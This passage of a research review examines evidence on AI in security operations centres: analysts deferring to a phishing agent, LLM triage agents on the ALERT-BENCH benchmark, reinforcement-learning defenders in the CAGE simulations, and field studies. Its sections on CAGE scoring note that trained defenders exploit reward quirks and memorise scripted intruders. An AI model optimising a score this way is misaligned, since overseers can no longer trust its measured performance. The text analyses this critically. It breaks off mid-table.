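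These error rates can also replace the guesses used to calculate the containment threshold. The guesses in the server example were that a reviewer misses 20% of attacks and approves 10% of wrongful containments, which gave a threshold of 0.45. With the Aware group's rates of 12% and 54%, the threshold is 0.40. It changes little because the lower miss rate and the higher rate of wrongful approvals nearly cancel out. However, the Aware group was reviewing emails, which is a very different job from deciding whether to isolate a server.

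### Closing cleared emails unread

Bono argues that people do not need to read the emails that the agent clears, because they would mostly agree with its decisions. Bono also argues that automatic closure strikes "an optimal balance between productivity and protection". Readers can check this argument against the published error rates.

Suppose the agent catches 80% of attacks. Analysts who read only the flagged emails confirm 88% of those, so recall is 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.70. If they read the cleared emails too, they catch 54% of the remaining fifth. This adds 0.20 × 0.54 = 0.11 and lifts recall to 0.81, about level with the 0.82 that the control group's error rates imply. (Elsewhere Bono gives the control group's recall as 0.79.) The same error rates also give the false alarms, and the times per email give the workload:

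| Arrangement | Recall | False alarms per 25 emails | Analyst minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts without the agent | 0.82 | 7.1 | 57 |
| Analysts read everything and see the verdicts | 0.81 | 3.2 | 50 |
| Analysts read flagged emails, the rest close unread | 0.70 | 0.5 | 13 |
| Agent alone | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0 |

Automatic closure saves about 37 of the 50 minutes and lowers recall by 11 points. Bono reports no statistically significant loss of recall compared with the control group and infers that the gain in speed doesn't reduce protection. But one stated aim of the trial was to test whether recall would stay close to that of manual work, for example within three percentage points. With an imperfect agent, Bono estimates that recall is four points lower after adjusting for the analysts' experience, and the unadjusted averages differ by nine. A non-significant result in a trial of this size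 doesn't establish that recall stayed the same.

Whether 11 points of recall are worth the time depends on how rare attacks are. In the trial, analysts found one attack for every 68 minutes they spent reading cleared emails, compared with one every four minutes for flagged emails. At the pool's rate of about 12% malicious, 1,000 reported emails would include 118 attacks, and the agent would clear 24 of them. Reading all 882 cleared emails would take 27 hours and find 13 of the 24, or one every two hours. At $10 for ten minutes of an analyst's time, that is about $125 per attack. Many companies would pay that to learn that somebody is phishing their staff. But in a SOC with no spare hours, reading the cleared emails would delay work on other alerts, and there Bono's recommendation looks much better.

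Analysts could also read some of the emails instead of all or none. Bono's argument that analysts would only agree with the agent applies to analysts who can see its verdict. The control group, which couldn't, caught 83% of the same attacks. If analysts judged the cleared emails with the verdicts hidden and did as well as the control group, total recall would be 0.87. But this would produce about seven false alarms per 25 emails and save no time, so it makes sense only for a sample. A SOC that had analysts judge a random tenth of the cleared emails this way could at least estimate roughly how many attacks its agent misses.

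The last row of the table weakens the case for approval before action. When analysts checked the agent's flags, there were half as many false alarms as when the agent decided alone, but recall fell from 0.80 to 0.70. The analysts dismissed about one real attack for each false alarm they stopped. If a flag only moves an email to quarantine, from which anyone can restore it, the SOC would probably do better to let the agent act and have people handle complaints.

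### How far to trust the trial

All these calculations are based on planted errors, which may differ from real ones. Bono created the wrong clearances from attacks that the agent had recognised. An attack that really fools the agent is probably better disguised, so people might miss it more often than the control group did (17%). People reading cleared emails would then find fewer attacks than calculated. The borrowed justifications were also generic, whereas an agent that is really wrong might give a reason tailored to the email, which could be more persuasive.

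The order of the emails may explain some of the deference. In the Aware group, the wrongly cleared attack always came among the last 20 emails, after the flagged ones, while in the control group it could come anywhere. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but without the verdicts, so its error rate on these emails would separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono does not report it.

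Bono excluded 13 people who scored below 40%, four of them from the control group. This probably matters little, because the exclusion can't have removed the people who deferred most to the agent. Somebody who copied it on every email would have got 23 of 25 right.

Two more serious limits are that all the attacks came from 11 emails sent to one company and that Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The second limit also applies to an earlier randomised trial, summarised in Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment*, which gave the Copilot for Security assistant to some of 147 security professionals to measure its effect on their productivity. Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* has since described a preview version of the phishing agent that also triages some identity and cloud alerts, and it cites the agent's results in controlled evaluations. However, a trial on emails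 is weak evidence of how well the agent would handle an alert like the 02:10 login.

### When most alarms are false

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, used suspicious logins to test whether people triage worse when more of the alarms are false. In 2019 they recruited 52 people at the University of North Carolina Wilmington through computing mailing lists, the university's IT security office and two security courses. Most were probably students, although Layman and Roden point out that novices often do front-line triage too.

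Each alarm concerned a user who had logged in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins, such as Seattle and Moscow within two hours. Participants saw the number of logins, the type of internet provider and the likelihood that the user had disguised their location with a virtual private network. They also had a guide to typical travel times. They escalated or dismissed each alarm without feedback on whether they were right. One group judged 25 true and 25 false alarms, and the other judged seven true and 43 false. The analysis covers 51 people, excluding one who failed an attention check.

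| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were true | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Layman and Roden conclude that a lower false alarm rate would make analysts substantially more accurate. The second row seems to support them, but most of the drop is the base-rate problem again. Suppose every participant escalates 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones. In the first group that gives 20 true and five false escalations, so 80% are true. In the second it gives 5.6 true and 8.6 false, so only 39% are true, although nobody's judgement is any worse. The average share of correct decisions was in fact almost the same in both groups, at 75% and 76%. (The abstract's "47% lower precision" is a drop of 47 percentage points, or 59% in relative terms.)

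The extra time is harder to explain away. People who faced mostly false alarms spent an average of 21.4 seconds on each alarm, compared with 15.6 seconds for the other group. They may have had to think harder because they saw too few real attacks to learn what one looks like. Or false alarms may take longer to judge, which Layman and Roden did not test.

The experiment can't settle whether people miss more attacks when attacks are rare. With only seven true alarms, each miss lowers a participant's detection rate by 14 percentage points. The medians are close, but the average detection rate was 69% in the group with mostly false alarms and 78% in the other, a gap just short of statistical significance. Layman and Roden cite two earlier experiments that suggest rarity does make detection worse. Sawyer and Hancock found in 2018 that people detected fewer malicious emails as those emails became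 rarer, and Dutt and colleagues found in 2012 that people who had trained on many threats later judged alarms better than people who had trained on few. Even a false alarm rate of 86% is low compared with that of a SOC where one alert in 10,000 comes from a successful attack.

### Language models as advisers

Asking a language model questions may also help analysts with unfamiliar evidence. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* with 58 people, none of them professional analysts. In the easier task, 34 people from mixed backgrounds sorted emails into phishing and legitimate. In the harder one, 24 people with computer science training looked for intrusions in tables of network traffic. Everyone worked partly alone and partly with a model, Llama 2 for the emails and GPT-4 for the traffic.

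| Task | Measure | Alone | With the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Recall | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Phishing | Precision | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Intrusions | Recall | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Intrusions | Precision | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Help made the most difference where people were weakest. On the intrusion task, a person and the model together also found more attacks than the model did alone, since the model's own recall was 0.50. These results are encouraging, but each person judged only six emails or four traffic samples, half of them with help. Everyone worked alone first on the intrusion task, so practice may account for part of the gain. Both models are also much less capable than current ones.

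Tariq and colleagues found that participants who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer in 28 cases and ignored it in 14. Participants who had been right switched to the model's wrong answer in eight cases. So participants rejected good advice more often than they were misled by bad advice, perhaps because good advice was more common. Tariq and colleagues don't report how often participants resisted a wrong answer, so the rate of over-reliance is unknown.

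In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) compared 11 master's students who worked unaided with 10 who could use any language model they liked. The tasks ranged from easy (spotting phishing, ranking passwords) to hard (matching defences to kinds of attack). The group with models did better on easy and medium tasks. Its biggest advantage was in recognising that an email was legitimate, which 88% of its members did, compared with 18% of the unaided group.

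Much of the paper's reporting is too thin to rely on. It gives the unaided group's scores on the phishing questions as 64% to 100%, which excludes the 18%. Ten people could not produce a score of 88%, so presumably some didn't answer. The text says that students with models often matched redundancy to the wrong threats, but the chart shows all of them matching it to ransomware. The paper does not describe random assignment, and the two groups' average ages differed by more than four years.

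Pekaric and colleagues also claim that psychologically resilient people gain most from a model. The claim rests on ten people whose resilience scores hardly differed, with a standard deviation of less than one point on a scale from 6 to 30. On the hard tasks, the link was not significant in the group with models.

On the hard matching task, all ten students with models gave the same answer for two of the four defences, whereas no more than six of the 11 unaided students agreed on any answer. This finding deserves a better test, because if language models make people agree, a second analyst who consults the same model is a much weaker check than she appears to be.

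### Explanations and confident wording

How a system words its advice may affect whether people follow it. In the phishing task, Tariq and colleagues found that people were much more likely to follow a definite answer, such as "This is a phishing email", than a hedged one. Their reported coefficient corresponds to nearly five times the odds. But they did not vary the wording at random, so the model may have been definite about obvious phishing emails, which people would have agreed about anyway.

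Malamas and Koutras observed a similar effect in a simulated SOC, where people triaged a stream of alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted assertive recommendations more readily than hedged ones, and some mentioned the tool's tone when they explained why. They gradually came to accept everything, and this happened faster after a run of high-confidence recommendations and more slowly when confidence varied more. Participants who saw a misleading recommendation early kept overriding the tool even after it improved.

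These findings are plausible, but the paper doesn't report the number of participants, effect sizes or statistical tests. The design is also unclear. Malamas and Koutras write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same behaviour from the tool. If so, everyone saw the same early error, and the comparison must be between people who noticed it and people who didn't. The assertively worded alerts may also have been easier, as in Tariq and colleagues' study. A convincing test would show different people the same alert and the same verdict in different words. Chowdhury and Tanvir also write that there are few experiments on how such signals change analysts' decisions.

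Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, systematically varied how explanations were presented. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students each triaged 16 alerts, four with each of four styles of explanation. The counterfactual style stated what would have changed the verdict, for instance that the alert would have ranked lower if the address had not been on a list of known threats. The combined style showed a confidence bar, with written reasons available on request.

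| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Combined | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

Rajhans, who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, interprets the last column as trust calibration. But the scale measures only how much people trust the system, and the paper doesn't report how often the AI was right. If the AI was right on 90% of the alerts, a display that persuaded everyone to agree every time would score 90% and beat all four styles. Accuracy and trust rise together in the table, as one would expect if the better explanations were simply more persuasive. To rule this out, Rajhans would have to report accuracy separately for the alerts the AI got wrong.

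The paper also reports that novices over-trusted written reasons, but it doesn't give separate figures for students and analysts. Every group received explanations, so the results can't show whether any of the four styles is better than none. The workload result may be the most useful, because analysts have to read explanations all shift and counterfactuals were clearly the most tiring style.

### A comparison from outside the SOC

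National security researchers have run much larger experiments on automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer.

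People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginner's overconfidence, where people who know a little about AI rely on it too much and people who know more learn its limits. For a SOC, this would suggest that a short introduction to an AI tool could make analysts more credulous than no introduction.

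The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because it measures whether participants switched their answers, not whether they were wrong. Somebody who switches may be correcting a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing can reasonably take advice from a system described as having "extensive testing". The advice was wrong in four of its eight versions, regardless of how the system was described. Because the AI had no true reliability for participants to match, the experiment can't show which group relied on it the right amount.

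Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the task with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 young people with some university education from the earlier survey. The cadets switched 6.5% of the time, about half as often as the civilians, who switched 11.6% of the time. The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14% and 23%, but a similar ratio. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for well-tested advice as for advice still in testing, a distinction that made no real difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI improve calibration, but acknowledge they can't prove it.

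A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice aircraft right and the civilians 52%, so the cadets had better reason to keep their first answer. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI tools became far more familiar in that time. To isolate the effect of training, the researchers would have to compare cadets and civilians who did equally well in practice.

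## Tests of machines that decide without an analyst

Researchers who test a machine alone can count its own mistakes, whereas Bono had to plant the phishing agent's mistakes. These researchers need no volunteers, so they can test thousands of decisions. But they use recorded or simulated networks, where a machine may score well by exploiting features that a real network lacks.

### ALERT-BENCH

An AI agent in a SOC starts with an alert and has to find the rest of the evidence itself. Tsegai and colleagues built the ALERT-BENCH benchmark to test this. They took four days of logs from a public dataset that labels attack events and replayed them through a working SIEM to generate alerts. For each alert, the agent can look up related alerts, follow a user name or address through the logs, and compare activity over time. It then escalates or dismisses the alert. The sample contains 1,247 alerts,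 225 of them from the attack.

The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent. All five ran on GPT-4.1, a language model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

| Design | How it reaches a verdict | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 40% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in light of the last result | 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 54% |
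| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 51% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising | 70% |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, missed 40.4% of attack alerts, the lowest share of any design tested. Chain-of-Verification, the most elaborate, missed the most (70.2%) and processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt, which makes it far more expensive to run.

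The five designs often missed different attack alerts. A SOC that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would catch 199 of the 225 attack alerts and miss only 12%, but it would also escalate 143 harmless ones.

### Why the agents missed attacks

Tsegai and colleagues examined the record of every investigation and found three patterns. The clearest was that the agents treated an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or the wrong name.

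Across the five designs, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those dismissals (18.4%) were wrong. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an alert dismissed this way was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random, and the empty search was no evidence that it was harmless. But empty searches can't be the whole explanation for the missed attacks, because the agents had found some records in about two-thirds of them.

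Self-review also introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly added false alarms, which rose from 8 to 65, whereas Chain-of-Verification missed more real attacks, catching 67 instead of 121. Self-Refine usually changed a verdict without finding any new records, so in those cases it was only reinterpreting what it had already read.

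In the last pattern, agents investigated no harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, although a dismissed alert may get no further review. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before each dismissal and 1.24 before each escalation. This partly overlaps with the first pattern, because an agent that dismisses alerts when it finds nothing will have fewer successful searches before its dismissals. To separate the two patterns, researchers would have to make the agents search further and check whether their verdicts improved.

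### AIDA

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to avoid these failures. It divides the work between three roles played by a language model and one ordinary program, all of which use a shared record that nobody can overwrite. It handles an alert in five steps:

1. The Strategist, a language model, decides what evidence it needs.
2. The Executor, an ordinary program, runs the searches and records the results. It distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed. The Strategist can ask for up to five searches per round.
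3. The Strategist commits itself to a verdict and cites the evidence for it.
4. The Adversary checks the verdict against the evidence without seeing the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that something important is missing.
5. The Judge decides, or orders another round of searches, up to three rounds in all. It may dismiss an alert only if the evidence supports a harmless explanation or the investigation was thorough enough to justify closing it.

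In one case, an employee's mail account had seven successful logins from one internal address within three minutes. The Strategist classified the logins as an attack with 95% confidence because no person logs in that fast. The Adversary pointed out that a mail program reconnecting would look the same and that there had been no failed logins. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

On the full sample, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, including 12 harmless ones. Three of the missed alerts came from log lines that were identical to harmless ones except for the time and a process number.

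The debate seems to have contributed little to the low miss rate. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, always to dismiss a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated. It never reversed a decision to clear a real attack, and it never ordered a second round of debate. In a separate test on 300 alerts, the Strategist without the Adversary and the Judge caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full AIDA system. It raised five false alarms to AIDA's one but used less than a fifth as much text.

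The Strategist's instructions may explain much of the improvement. They include warnings that a missed attack is worse than a needless escalation, that a search that finds nothing doesn't mean an alert is harmless, and that for scanning "the alert payload itself" is often the only evidence. This advice suits ALERT-BENCH because nearly all of its attack alerts come from scanning, and the researchers had adjusted their instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four days. They don't report how Direct-Prompt would do with the same advice. A SOC that already runs a simple agent could try the advice before paying for a debate.

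### Two rules that beat the agents

Each alert in the sample names the detection rule that raised it, and the attack alerts are concentrated in very few rules:

| Detection rule | Attack alerts | Harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Web server returned a "bad request" type of error | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated errors of this type from one source | 33 | 0 |
| All other rules | 5 | 1,022 |

A filter that escalates every alert from the first two rules and dismisses the rest would catch 220 of the 225 attack alerts, or 97.8%, with no false alarms. It would beat AIDA on both detection and false alarms without reading any logs.

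The comparison is unfair to the agents in one respect, because only someone who has seen the answers knows that these two rules are perfect in this sample. On most company networks, broken links and badly written programs cause the same errors. The agents had to work out that these ones were hostile, and agents of the five common designs clearly had difficulty doing so.

But this concentration limits what the results mean. They show how well an agent recognises one intruder scanning a web server, which is the sort of activity that the supercomputing centre's router blocked automatically. The other five attack alerts came from scanning of other services and from an intruder gaining administrator rights. AIDA missed four of them, which is discouraging. Five alerts are too few to establish an error rate, but they are the only evidence in the main sample about attacks other than web scanning.

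An agent can also miss some of an attack's alerts and still alert an analyst to the attack. Direct-Prompt escalated 86 of the 126 alerts raised when the attacker guessed file names on the web server, and an analyst would have needed only one of them to discover the scan. By that standard, even the weaker agents did better than their miss rates suggest. AIDA, however, missed all three alerts from the scanning of other services, so an analyst who relied on it would not have known about that scanning.

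Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA on logs of a different attack, which included password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, with two false alarms. This result is more encouraging, although with only 20 attack alerts, the true miss rate could be as high as about one in four.

The choice of language model matters greatly. With the same instructions, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, caught only five of the 54 attack alerts. The researchers ran the five common designs only on GPT-4.1, which is much weaker than current models, so the designs' miss rates of 40% and more don't show the best that such agents can do today.

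AIDA takes about 13 seconds and costs about $0.11 per alert. At the supercomputing centre, which had 13,764 alerts a day left after automatic blocking, it would cost about $1,500 a day. If the false alarm rate stayed the same and every alert were harmless, AIDA would send analysts about 160 alerts a day, or 18 for each member of staff. They could manage that many, but nobody knows whether the error rates would be the same on another network.

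### Incident summaries

An agent that closes a case also has to leave a record of it for colleagues, auditors and lawyers. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could write that record on its own. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the case notes from 50 real incidents at Google and asked it for summaries. Google analysts, who were not told which summaries were which, then compared these with the ones people had written at the time.

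In 211 comparisons, the analysts preferred the human summary 61% of the time. The model's summaries omitted critical details in 35% of cases and contained inaccuracies in 42%. The task was easier than triage in one way, because the notes already contained everything the model needed. However, the study took place in 2024 with a model that Google has long since replaced, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

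Analysts who edited the model's drafts did much better. Two other analysts preferred the edited version in 77% of cases and the original human summary in 11%. However, the comparison gave the edited drafts an advantage. Analysts had written the originals during ordinary work, while the editors worked from a finished case and knew they were in a study. A fairer comparison would have been with the summaries that the same participants wrote from a blank page.

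### How simulated networks score a defender

ALERT-BENCH ends with a verdict, so it can't test containment, where each action changes what the intruder does next. Researchers test containment in simulators. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a simulated network, which exists only as program code, from an emulated one, which runs on virtual machines. Simulation is much faster, which matters because automated defenders learn by trial and error over a huge number of games.

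The best-known simulator is CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym), which hosts a series of public contests called the CAGE challenges. In the second, CAGE 2, a program defends a small company network against a scripted intruder who starts on an employee's computer and tries to reach a critical "operational" server. Each turn, the defender can watch the network, examine a machine, remove malicious software, set up a decoy or restore a machine to a clean state. It loses points as the game goes on, as *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out:

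| Event in one turn | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Intruder has administrator access to a user's computer | 0.1 |
| Intruder has administrator access to a server | 1 |
| Intruder disrupts the operational server | 10 |
| Defender restores a machine | 1 |

A perfect score is therefore zero, which requires that the intruder never gains such access and the defender never restores anything, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) explains that the penalty for restoring a machine represents the disruption to people using it. Without the penalty, the best policy might be to restore everything constantly.

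The 1-point charge for restoring a machine corresponds to F, the damage from a wrongful containment, in the containment threshold. Suppose 30 turns remain and the intruder would stay on one machine without spreading. Leaving a user's computer alone loses the defender 3 points if the intruder is there, so restoring it is worthwhile when the probability of an intrusion exceeds one in three. For a server, the threshold is one in 30. The game therefore makes a defender quicker to restore servers than users' computers. The order was the opposite in the earlier example because isolating the server by mistake did 400 times as much damage as isolating the laptop by mistake. A defender trained on CAGE 2 could be dangerously quick to take down a company's servers.

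The scoring may also encourage poor habits within the game. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) notes that the penalty for restoring a machine is as large as the penalty for losing a server for a turn. An intruder has to pass through users' computers to reach the operational server, so a defender that saves points by leaving those computers infected lets the intruder get closer. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) also found faults in the simulator itself. They report in *CybORG++* that only some kinds of break-in reliably lost the defender points, and that the simulator sometimes failed to show break-ins to the defender.

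### Trained defenders on changed networks

Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues entered six trained defenders in CAGE 2 (*Beyond CAGE*, 2022). Their best, Multi-Ensemble, combined the votes of 37 trained models and took second place. It scored −57 over the contest's set of games, compared with −824 for a simple rule that only restored machines and −3,112 for a defender that did nothing.

They then changed the network without retraining the defenders. The table compares Multi-Ensemble with Tuned PPO, a single model that had finished tenth:

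| Network | Multi-Ensemble | Tuned PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −57 | −73 |
| Four users' computers swapped, with new attack routes | −166 | −95 |
| Two servers swapped | −172 | −166 |
| Extra attack routes only | −71 | −74 |

Swapping two servers tripled Multi-Ensemble's losses, even though the rest of the network stayed the same. Its lead over the simpler model also shrank or disappeared, so its contest result was a poor guide to how it would do elsewhere. Adding attack routes did the least harm, and the researchers think this is the most realistic change because a company usually knows what its machines are but not every path between them. Even the worst result in the table is far better than the restoring rule's −824, which barely changed when the network did.

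Wolk and colleagues also altered one of the scripted intruders so that it wasted turns attacking machines it already held. The restoring rule and a defender that acted at random both did better against this clumsier opponent, but five of the six trained defenders did worse, and Multi-Ensemble's losses rose by 38%. Those five had apparently learned the original intruder's routine, and the altered one took paths they had not seen.

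King, Bowman and Huang (2025) explain why such defenders are brittle in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Most receive the network as a fixed list of machines, so they learn to respond to a machine's position on the list rather than its function, such as handling mail. Reordering the list alone can leave them performing no better than chance. King and colleagues instead give their defender a map of the machines and their connections, and report that it can handle networks it was not trained on. This addresses changes in the network, but the defender still learns from simulated intruders.

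### What the scores leave out

The fourth challenge, CAGE 4, uses a larger network and a team of defending programs. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audits the challenge using two published defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. The audit found that the simulator deducts a point for every attempt to restore a machine, although the challenge's published scoring tables don't list this penalty. These deductions account for 41.4% of the points KEEP loses. Two defenders could therefore protect the network equally well and score very differently because one restores machines more often.

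Luck also affects the scores. KEEP makes some choices at random, and the uncertainty range around its average score is about 20 points wide, while only 4.65 points separate first and second place in the contest's ranking.

Rice and colleagues originally wanted to measure what a human supervisor adds to a trained defender, and their audit found a problem in the simulator that can distort this measurement. If a supervisor sends an order while a defending program is still carrying out its previous action, the simulator discards the order without an error message. If the order was to restore a machine, the simulator still deducts a point for the restoration. The researchers used a scripted rule as the supervisor. By KEEP's own measure, 65.2% of the rule's restorations were correct, compared with 45.6% of KEEP's. Yet with the rule in charge of restoring, the team scored 333 points worse than KEEP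 alone, almost entirely because of these deductions. When the rule waited until the programs were free, there was no clear difference in score.

Real response software could fail in the same way. An analyst who uses her veto while a playbook is running needs to know whether the software received the order, carried it out or dropped it, and she could not learn this from a log of the orders she gave.

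The audit also included a harsher scripted intruder, which returns to captured machines and does as much damage as possible. Both defenders lost about six times as many points. Any defender would lose some of those extra points, since this intruder goes straight for the events with the largest penalties. But the increase means that a published score measures a defender's performance against one particular opponent. Rice and colleagues know of no SOC whose response software learned its policy this way.

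### People and programs in the same game

Few researchers have put people and automated defenders in the same position. Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) did so in *Bounded Reasoning*, using a 40-round game on a network of six nodes that hold different amounts of data. Each round, the defender picks one node to protect while an automated attacker picks one to attack, and the attacker succeeds if the choices differ. The 80 human players worked in software and IT services and were recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. Half of them saw forecasts of the attacker's moves.

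People protected an average of 85.9% of the data with the forecasts and 85.3% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two automated defenders did better than the people in rounds 11 to 20 and worse in the other rounds. In the last ten rounds, when the attacker was most purposeful, people did slightly better.

This is weak evidence that people defend better than programs. The differences were small, and Aref and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive only. The automated defenders also began by choosing mostly at random and were still learning during the 40 rounds. A well-trained program might have won easily.

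The game also leaves little room for skill. If all six nodes held the same amount of data, a defender who picked one at random would lose a node in five rounds out of six and still protect 1 − (5/6 × 1/6) = 86.1% of the data on average. The nodes in the experiment were unequal, so the exact figure would differ, but the human players probably did little better than random guessing.

Their choices did follow a pattern that the programs lacked. People returned to the same node after 27% to 36% of successful defences, depending on the group, but after only 8% to 13% of failures. After a failure, an intruder who noticed this could attack the node the player had just guarded, because the player was less likely to protect it than any of the others. The habit may not carry over to a SOC, because none of the players was a working analyst and SOC staff have far more information than players choosing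 among six nodes.

### Patching a service that people are using

In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which machines had to balance protecting services against interrupting them. Vyas and colleagues cite a description of its goal as systems that find, prove and correct software flaws in real time without human help. Seven machines reached the final, where each ran the same services, attacked its rivals' copies and could patch its own.

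Under the scoring rules, patching a service could gain or lose a machine points. In each round, the machine's score for a service was the product of three numbers: how well the service was running, how secure it was, and how many rivals the machine had successfully attacked through a flaw in that service. The security number was 2 if no rival broke in and 1 if one did. Installing a patch took the service offline for a round, so its score for that round was zero.

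Suppose 20 rounds remain, the service runs perfectly, and the machine isn't attacking anyone, which sets the third number at 1. Let q be the chance that a rival breaks in during any one round. Without a patch, the machine's expected score is 20 × (2 − q) points. With a perfect patch, it scores nothing for one round and 2 points for each of the other 19, for a total of 38. Patching raises the expected score only if q is above 0.1. If the patch also slows the service enough to cut the score by a tenth, the total drops to 34.2 and q has to exceed 0.29. A machine that patched every flaw immediately could therefore lose to one that left some unpatched.

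This is the same kind of calculation as the containment threshold, but the machines had a large advantage. DARPA had already set the penalty for an outage, so the machines only had to estimate the chance of an attack. In a company, someone also has to estimate how much an outage would cost.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, added language models and real software. The finalists' systems searched widely used open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted, and wrote patches without human help. By DARPA's count, they found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, and also found 18 real flaws. A patch had to remove the flaw without breaking the program. But nobody was using the programs during the contest, so the systems never had to decide whether a fix was worth interrupting service.

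## Studies of AI in working security centres

Field studies follow analysts who use AI on real alerts, under time pressure and accountable for the results. These conditions are realistic, but researchers have little control over them. They rarely know for certain which alerts were attacks, and the analysts usually decide when to use the tool. Such studies provide good evidence of how analysts respond to AI advice, but much weaker evidence of whether those responses were right.

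### Questions to GPT-4 at eSentire

In May 2023, analysts at eSentire, a managed security provider, began using the language model GPT-4 in a voluntary pilot. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 3,090 questions that 45 of these analysts asked over ten months. The largest group, 31%, was about commands. Typically an analyst pasted in a command and asked what it did. Requests to write or improve text made up 22%, and questions about code and search patterns made up 11%. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of questions.

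Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts kept their authority over decisions and preferred evidence to recommendations. The analysts did keep that authority, but they had little opportunity to hand it to the model. The model had no access to the internet or to eSentire's internal systems, so it could not have looked up the 02:10 login or disabled the account. Company policy also barred analysts from entering confidential data, so an analyst who wanted a verdict would have had to describe the whole case herself without that data. The obvious way to use such a tool was to ask about one puzzling command and judge the rest of the case without it. Analysts might ask for verdicts far more often if the model could read the logs.

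The 4% also counts only what analysts requested. When they asked about a command, the model often pointed out suspicious behaviour, described the risk and recommended next steps, so an analyst could get something close to a verdict without asking for one. Singh and colleagues did not code the model's answers and had no data on how accurate or fast the resulting decisions were, so the study can't show how many decisions the model influenced.

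One of the 45 analysts asked about 600 of the questions, while 34 were light users. Thirteen stopped within two months, including one who had just received two wrong answers in a row and another whose request the model had refused. But nine of the thirteen showed no sign of frustration, and two other analysts continued for months despite apparent errors, so bad answers don't seem to have made many analysts stop.

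### An agent in a university SOC

The agent that Banstola and colleagues built for a university SOC had more influence over decisions, because it gathered the evidence, reached a verdict and recommended what to do. From late April 2026, analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced could use it on any ticket they chose. The researchers limited access to this group to reduce the risk that users would overlook the agent's mistakes. Over the next three months, six analysts used it on 108 tickets, and three of them handled 100 of those.

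The researchers compared each of the agent's drafts with the report that the analyst finally filed. On 98 tickets (91%), the analyst reused at least some of the draft's text, and on 35 of these she kept it essentially word for word. Analysts accepted the agent's judgement less often. Their verdict matched its verdict on 72 tickets, or 67%. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| Agent's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | As uncertain | As malicious |
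|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
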